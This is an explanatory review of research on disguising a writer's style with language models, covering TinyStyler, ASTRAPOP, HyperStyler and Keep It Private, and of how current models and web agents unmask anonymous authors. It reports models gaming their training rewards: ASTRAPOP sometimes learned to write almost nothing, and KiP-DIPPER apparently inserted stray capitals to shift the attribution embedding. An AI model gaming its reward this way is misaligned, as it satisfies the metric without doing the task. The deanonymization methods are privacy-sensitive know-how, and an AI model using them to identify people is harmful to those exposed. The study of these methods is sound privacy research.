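- **Reconstruction.** The researchers took 8 million Reddit comments by about a million users and paraphrased each one. The model learned to rebuild the original comment from the paraphrase and the original's Style embedding.
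- **Filtering.** They then gave the model one author's paraphrase with another author's embedding, which turned reconstruction into style transfer. They did this for 160,000 random pairs of authors, with five attempts each. They kept only rewrites that passed thresholds for meaning, Away and Towards, and chose the best one for each pair. About 40,000 examples remained.
- **Self-distillation.** They trained the model further on those examples, this time with the original text as input. The model thus learned from its own best work, and the finished system no longer needs a paraphraser.

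Users can also have TinyStyler write five versions and keep the one with the best scores, a step known as reranking.

TinyStyler's Joint scores were 0.40 on the Random set, 0.45 on Single and 0.36 on Diverse. Reranking raised them to 0.43, 0.48 and 0.39, higher than every other method's scores. GPT-4 scored 0.30–0.33. The next table gives details for the Single set, where topic interferes least.

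| System | Away | Towards | Sim | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| STYLL (BLOOM) | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| ParaGuide, λ = 800 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| TinyStyler | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| TinyStyler, reranked | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

For anyone who only wants to hide, a plain paraphrase (first row) did as well as TinyStyler. It moved the posts as far from their authors and kept as much of the meaning, without trying to imitate anyone. Its Joint score is low only because it made no progress towards the target. On the Diverse set, paraphrasing again matched TinyStyler on Away (0.83 against 0.84) and kept more meaning (0.70 against 0.58). TinyStyler moved posts further from their authors only on the Random set, where it again kept less meaning. In these tests, borrowing another writer's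 style seems to add little to the distance that paraphrasing already creates.

Borrowing a style could still help in ways that Away doesn't measure. If many people use the same paraphraser, their texts may all end up in a similar style, whereas giving each person a different target style would keep them distinct. The paper doesn't test this.

Neither Columbia paper repeats the search among 111,396 authors or tests identification in any other large pool. An Away score is an average distance between embeddings, so it doesn't show where the original author would rank among candidates, whether there are ten or thousands.

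The human ratings cover a simpler task, converting text between formal and informal, because people find individual styles hard to judge. Graduate students checked 150 rewrites from each system for formality, meaning and fluency. GPT-4 scored 0.91 overall, against 0.71 for TinyStyler and 0.39 for ParaGuide. TinyStyler's rewrites were nearly always fluent (0.98), but the students judged that only 77% kept the meaning, against 97% for GPT-4. In one of the paper's examples, TinyStyler was asked to make "is mayonnaise an instrument?" informal and turned the question into a claim, "oh wait mayonnaise is an instrument :(".

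### ASTRAPOP, HyperStyler and other newer work

ASTRAPOP, a sixth rewriting system with HIATUS funding, comes from the University of Southern California, under the same contract as Keep It Private. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using the STRAP recipe. They then rewarded it for rewrites that UAR placed close to the target author and far from the source author. They added a penalty for changes in length because the model sometimes learned to write little or nothing.

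The best version raised the Towards score from 0.137 to 0.164 and the Away score from 0.707 to 0.748, with a small loss of meaning. But the rewards and the final scores both came from UAR, so the gain might be smaller with another attribution model. STYLL moved the texts further from their authors (an Away score of 0.845) but lost much more of the meaning, partly because it sometimes copied content from the target's posts.

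The newest system, *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, September 2026), has no HIATUS funding. TinyStyler averages the embeddings of a target author's posts, but people write differently in different situations, so the average may resemble none of the posts. *HyperStyler* uses a trained component to give more weight to the posts whose style best suits the text being rewritten. A second component turns the resulting embedding into small changes to the rewriting model's weights.

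On the Reddit sets, HyperStyler's average Joint score was 0.418, against 0.399 for TinyStyler and 0.359 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. With reranking, HyperStyler scored 0.485 and TinyStyler 0.436. HyperStyler also led on blogs and news articles. The gain comes from better imitation, with a Towards score of 0.152 against 0.122. On Away, HyperStyler scored slightly lower than TinyStyler (0.818 against 0.860), and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.918. A writer who only wants to move away from their own style might therefore do better with GPT-5.4, though it kept only about as much meaning as HyperStyler did without reranking.

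Even the best imitations remain far from the target author's writing. In 2022, STYLL with BLOOM closed 11–16% of the gap, and HyperStyler closes about 15%. Differences in topic probably account for some of the remaining gap, but nobody knows how much more of it a faithful rewrite could close.

It is also unclear how well the Towards score matches what readers notice. In a human evaluation on passages from old books, *AuthorMix* found no significant correlation between people's judgements of style and a version of the score. The untrained raters often disagreed with one another, so they may be as much the cause as the score is. The same study shows that TinyStyler can fail badly on text unlike the Reddit comments it was trained on. It turned a line of dialogue into "I wanted to tell you all" followed by "and tell you all" four times.

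Imitating another writer's style with a language model can also reveal that a machine wrote the text. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate 400 everyday authors, using five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write. The models matched people's styles more closely in news and email than in blogs and forum posts, and a commercial detector still readily identified their output as AI-written. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, and they wrote new texts instead of rewriting existing ones. But a post that looks machine-written could draw attention on a forum where everyone else writes their own posts.

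### When the disguise points to a real person

The papers on ParaGuide, TinyStyler and HyperStyler all warn that malicious users could impersonate people. The tools can also harm someone when the user only wants privacy. If Ana rewrites her text in Ben's style and the imitation works, the evidence points to Ben as the author, and he may know nothing about it.

In the search among 111,396 authors, UAR almost never placed the target author in its top eight for the source author's original posts in the Single set. After STYLL rewrote those posts, the target appeared there 12–13% of the time. Patel and colleagues rightly count this as successful imitation, but it also means that about one conversion in eight put an uninvolved person on the shortlist. IARPA wants attribution tools partly to identify counterintelligence risks, where a false match could lead to an investigation. The consequences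 could be worse in a country that punishes dissidents.

Better imitation would make this more likely. The Joint score rewards progress towards the target, so researchers who try to raise it to protect privacy also raise the risk to the person imitated.

Imitating no particular person would be safer. Liu and colleagues recommend using the style of a community or a mixture of several authors, and allow their system to be used only on public datasets or with the target authors' explicit consent. *AuthorMix* also calls for consent before anyone models a living person. Community styles seem feasible. In another ASTRAPOP experiment, the system rewrote English essays by students with one native language to resemble those by students with another. A classifier assigned 66% of the rewrites to the new group and no longer to the old one. TinyStyler could also use a mixture, since it can average the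 embeddings of any number of texts by different authors. But none of these papers tests whether a mixed style hides a writer as well as a single author's style does, or whether the mixture might resemble another real person.

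## Keep It Private and tests against stronger identification

In *Keep It Private*, Calvin Bao and Marine Carpuat of the University of Maryland trained language models to move a text away from its author's style in any direction, rather than imitate another writer, as long as the result keeps its meaning and reads well. They tested the models on short Reddit comments, with far more candidate authors than in the JAMDEC and StyleRemix tests.

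### A reward for moving away

Nobody has a large collection of posts paired with well-disguised versions, so the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model writes several rewrites of a post, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, has four main parts:

- the distance between the UAR embeddings of the original and the rewrite
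- the similarity of the two texts' meaning embeddings
- the fluency of the rewrite, as judged by other models
- whether a CoLA classifier gives the rewrite the same verdict as the original, so that a casual post doesn't have to become formal.

The program combines them as follows:

reward = 3 log(distance) + 2 log(meaning) + log(fluency) + log(grammar).

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying distance³ × meaning² × fluency × grammar. An unchanged text has a distance of 0, so it gets the worst possible reward. The weights favour concealment over meaning. A rewrite with a distance of 0.40 and a meaning score of 0.80 gets 0.40³ × 0.80² = 0.041 from those two parts. If the distance rises to 0.45 and the meaning score falls to 0.75, the result is 0.051, so training favours the rewrite that hides the author better but loses some meaning. Two checks cancel the reward, one if the rewrite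 repeats any three-word sequence and the other if it is less than 0.8 or more than 1.4 times as long as the original.

The training rule is called self-critical because it compares the model's rewrites with one another. For each post, the model writes eight versions, and the program minimises

loss = sum of (average reward − this rewrite's reward) × log(probability of this rewrite).

Suppose the average reward is −3. For a rewrite that scores −2, the bracket is −1, so the loss falls when that rewrite becomes more probable. For a rewrite that scores −4, the bracket is +1, so the loss falls when that rewrite becomes less probable.

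The training data was 7.1 million comments by 30,000 Reddit users, none of whom appear in the tests. The two most successful versions, KiP-BART-Para and KiP-DIPPER, started from models that could already paraphrase.

### The search among 68,000 Reddit users

The main test used 16 comments from each of 100 authors. UAR searched for each author among 68,000 candidates, using other comments by the same people. The verification score in the table comes from a separate test, described below. The grammaticality scores seem to be relative to the original posts, which score 100.

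| Version of the comments | Recall at 8 | Verification score | Meaning | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 71.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Normalised case, spacing and punctuation | 30% | 71.5 | 99.0 | 90.1 |
| Round-trip translation | 56% | 71.8 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| Rules that push towards average style | 8% | 67.3 | 90.0 | 49.0 |
| BART-Para, before reward training | 18% | 62.4 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
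| DIPPER, heavy edits, before reward training | 10% | 62.6 | 83.4 | 77.1 |
| KiP-BART-Para | 4% | 46.6 | 77.1 | 61.5 |
| KiP-DIPPER | 2% | 42.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |

KiP-DIPPER cut the number of authors whom UAR ranked among its top eight candidates from 93 to 2. Lower-casing the text and tidying its spaces and punctuation was enough to hide 63 of the 93, which suggests that UAR relied heavily on how people type. An investigator could probably undo much of this by tidying the candidates' comments in the same way. Ordinary paraphrasing by DIPPER left 10 authors in the top eight, so reinforcement learning accounts for only the last 8 that KiP-DIPPER hid.

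Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Bao and Carpuat removed only the privacy reward from KiP-BART-Para, the average distance from the originals fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38. When they removed the guards instead, the distance rose to 0.63, but the meaning score fell from 0.77 to 0.38.

KiP-DIPPER had the lowest meaning score of the versions in the table. For example, one original comment says that half of a person's statements are true and a quarter "half true", but the rewrite says that "haLF" of them "Are true" and a quarter are false. The model may have learned to add stray capitals because they shift the UAR embedding. Another version, based on GPT-2, produced rewrites that averaged nearly five times the length of the originals, despite the length guard.

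KiP-DIPPER did better with human raters than on automatic scores. The raters compared 99 rewrites from each of four systems with the originals and marked each as a grammatical paraphrase, an ungrammatical paraphrase or not a paraphrase. KiP-DIPPER produced more grammatical paraphrases than KiP-BART-Para, round-trip translation or the rule-based method, although round-trip translation had much better automatic scores. Raters were told to overlook minor mistakes that might come from the original's grammar, which may explain part of the difference. They did not judge whether the rewrites hid the author.

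### A test that the training did not target

The training reward and the attribution test both used UAR, so the model could score well by learning UAR's particular weaknesses. The verification test is more informative because it uses a different method, comparing counts of short character sequences in two sets of comments to predict whether one person wrote both.

Here KiP-DIPPER lowered the verifier's score from 71.0 to 42.3. The score is roughly the share of pairs that the verifier judged correctly, with some credit for pairs it left undecided. Paraphrasing with DIPPER alone lowered it only to 62.6, so the reward training helped against a method it hadn't targeted. But the verifier still recognised about two pairs in five. Both texts in every test pair were by the same author, so the test doesn't show how often the verifier would wrongly match texts by different authors.

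The protection was much weaker on blogs. The test used two excerpts, averaging 211 words, from each of 200 bloggers. The disguise looked nearly perfect on attribution, where KiP-DIPPER cut UAR's recall at 8 from 51% to 1%, but the verification score fell only from 89.4 to 86.1. The rewrites were also 64% longer than the originals.

Bao and Carpuat also tested how the amount of text affects KiP-BART-Para's performance, varying the number of comments per author from 1 to 16. In the UAR search, recall at 8 rose only from 0% to 4% for its rewrites, compared with 2% to 93% for unmodified comments. In the verification test, KiP-BART-Para had an advantage over the originals at two and four comments, but no longer at eight. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the version's overall verification score of 46.6, which may average over several lengths.

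Someone who runs a pseudonymous account usually posts far more than eight comments, and each new post gives an investigator more text to compare. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) focuses on this accumulation, and lists Keep It Private and JAMDEC among the earlier methods closest to its own.

### Investigators who have seen rewritten text

All these tests use attribution and verification systems that have never seen the tool's output. An investigator who suspects rewriting could train on it.

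The appendix to *JAMDEC* includes a small experiment of this kind on AMT-3, a set of 27 scholarly texts by three authors. The researchers trained one attribution model on the original texts together with rewrites from JAMDEC and several older methods, and another on the rewrites alone. JAMDEC's drop rate was 4 percentage points against the first model, or about one text. It was −3 points against the second, which did slightly better on JAMDEC's rewrites than on the comparison texts. JAMDEC had hidden three texts from the ENS classifier in the main test.

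The older methods generally did no better. The paper lists a drop of 40 points for round-trip translation against the first model, but this is probably a misprint for 4, because the text calls JAMDEC's result the highest. The models may again have relied partly on topic, but the later retest on Enron emails, in which JAMDEC made almost no difference, supports the same conclusion.

Investigators can also look for signs that a machine has rewritten a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced Iyyer's figures on anonymous reviews and Reddit comments, reports that current language models do this well. Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the wording. It did not flag any of the fully human texts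 in the same sample. The study did not include rewrites by the HIATUS systems, but a rewrite that hides its author's identity could still be recognisable as machine-written.

### Reversing a paraphrase

Once investigators know that a text is a paraphrase, they can try to reconstruct the original. In *Are Paraphrases Generated by Large Language Models Invertible?* (2024), Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews trained a model to do this using pairs of Reddit comments and machine paraphrases. Two of the three work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also tests systems for HIATUS.

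All the comments came from two political forums, so topic was little help in identifying authors. For each test author, an identification system received four or five paraphrased comments and had to find the author among 100 candidates by matching these against the candidates' unparaphrased comments. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones. It was 18% with the paraphrases and 8% when the system instead used many attempted reconstructions of each comment.

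The reconstructions seldom recovered the exact wording, and sometimes that was impossible. If a paraphraser turns "HELLO WORLD" into "Greetings, Universe!", nothing in the result shows that the author typed in capitals. But to identify the author, a reconstruction only had to be closer in style to that author than to the other 99 candidates. The model also partly reversed paraphrases by GPT-4, which it had never seen in training, so an investigator may not need to know which tool the writer used.

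Rivera Soto and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew which comments were paraphrases. They also used ordinary paraphrases that weren't designed to hide the author. Reversing the output of Keep It Private or StyleRemix might be harder, but the HIATUS papers on those systems don't test this.

### Rewriting against current language models

Reversal needs a specially trained model and a list of suspects, but current language models can sometimes name an author from a single text without either. UAR ranked only 2% of authors among its top eight candidates when given one unmodified Reddit comment. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact account for 17% of comments and Fable 5.2 for 31%. The samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume that a single comment is too short to identify its author.

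The same study tested rewriting as a defence. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style less identifiable and keep the content. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author without a candidate list or web access.

| Texts | Identifying model | Author named, originals | Author named, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 41% | 15–16% |
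| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting cut identification of the private reviews by more than half, but it did little to protect stories and papers. It helped least with writers who were already familiar to the model. Of 34 stories by writers Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues didn't run Fable 5.2 on the rewrites, so the figures may understate how well the strongest model could identify their authors.

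Most people have a much smaller public record. Fable 5.2 identified only 2% of Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum in the previous year. For people the model can recognise, though, low average accuracy is less reassuring, because its confidence shows which answers to trust. On original texts, it was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that combines older measurements of vocabulary, syntax and readability with a language model's description of the style. This combination is probably harder to evade than a single embedding, because a rewrite has to change all of these features at once.

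### Clues in what a text says

A text's content, as well as its style, can help identify its author. In one case from the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and wellbeing. It cited British spelling and slightly non-native syntax, which a rewriting system could remove. It also cited the reviewer's description of their own field and a specialist position on a debate within it. A faithful rewrite would keep these because they are part of the review's content.

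The researchers estimated how much content alone can reveal by giving Opus 5.5 the title and abstract of each of 34 recent research papers and asking it to name two people who work on the problem, without asking who wrote the paper. One of the two was an author for 53% of the papers. When they gave it the full text and asked directly about authorship, the figure was 76%. An abstract contains some style too, but the result suggests that much of the risk would remain even if the wording changed completely. Citations are another clue. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and in 17% of the others.

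In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested identification that relies mainly on content. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A language model summarised what each person had revealed about their work, interests and background, and an agent with web access tried to find out who they were. The agent identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the answers it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

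The agent worked from the summary, so most of the original wording was gone before the search began. JAMDEC, StyleRemix or Keep It Private could have rewritten every comment without changing the result much if they kept the facts.

The 67% probably overstates the danger to careful people, because these users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had released after removing some identifying details. They judged that it identified nine of the scientists, though they couldn't confirm every match.

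Users also become easier to identify as they disclose more small details. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's activity into two profiles containing only opinions about films, then tried to match the halves. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, they linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

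A writer can reduce this risk by leaving out details or making them vaguer, but that changes the meaning, which authorship obfuscation is supposed to preserve. It also isn't always possible. For example, a whistleblower's account may be useful only because it contains facts that few people could have known.
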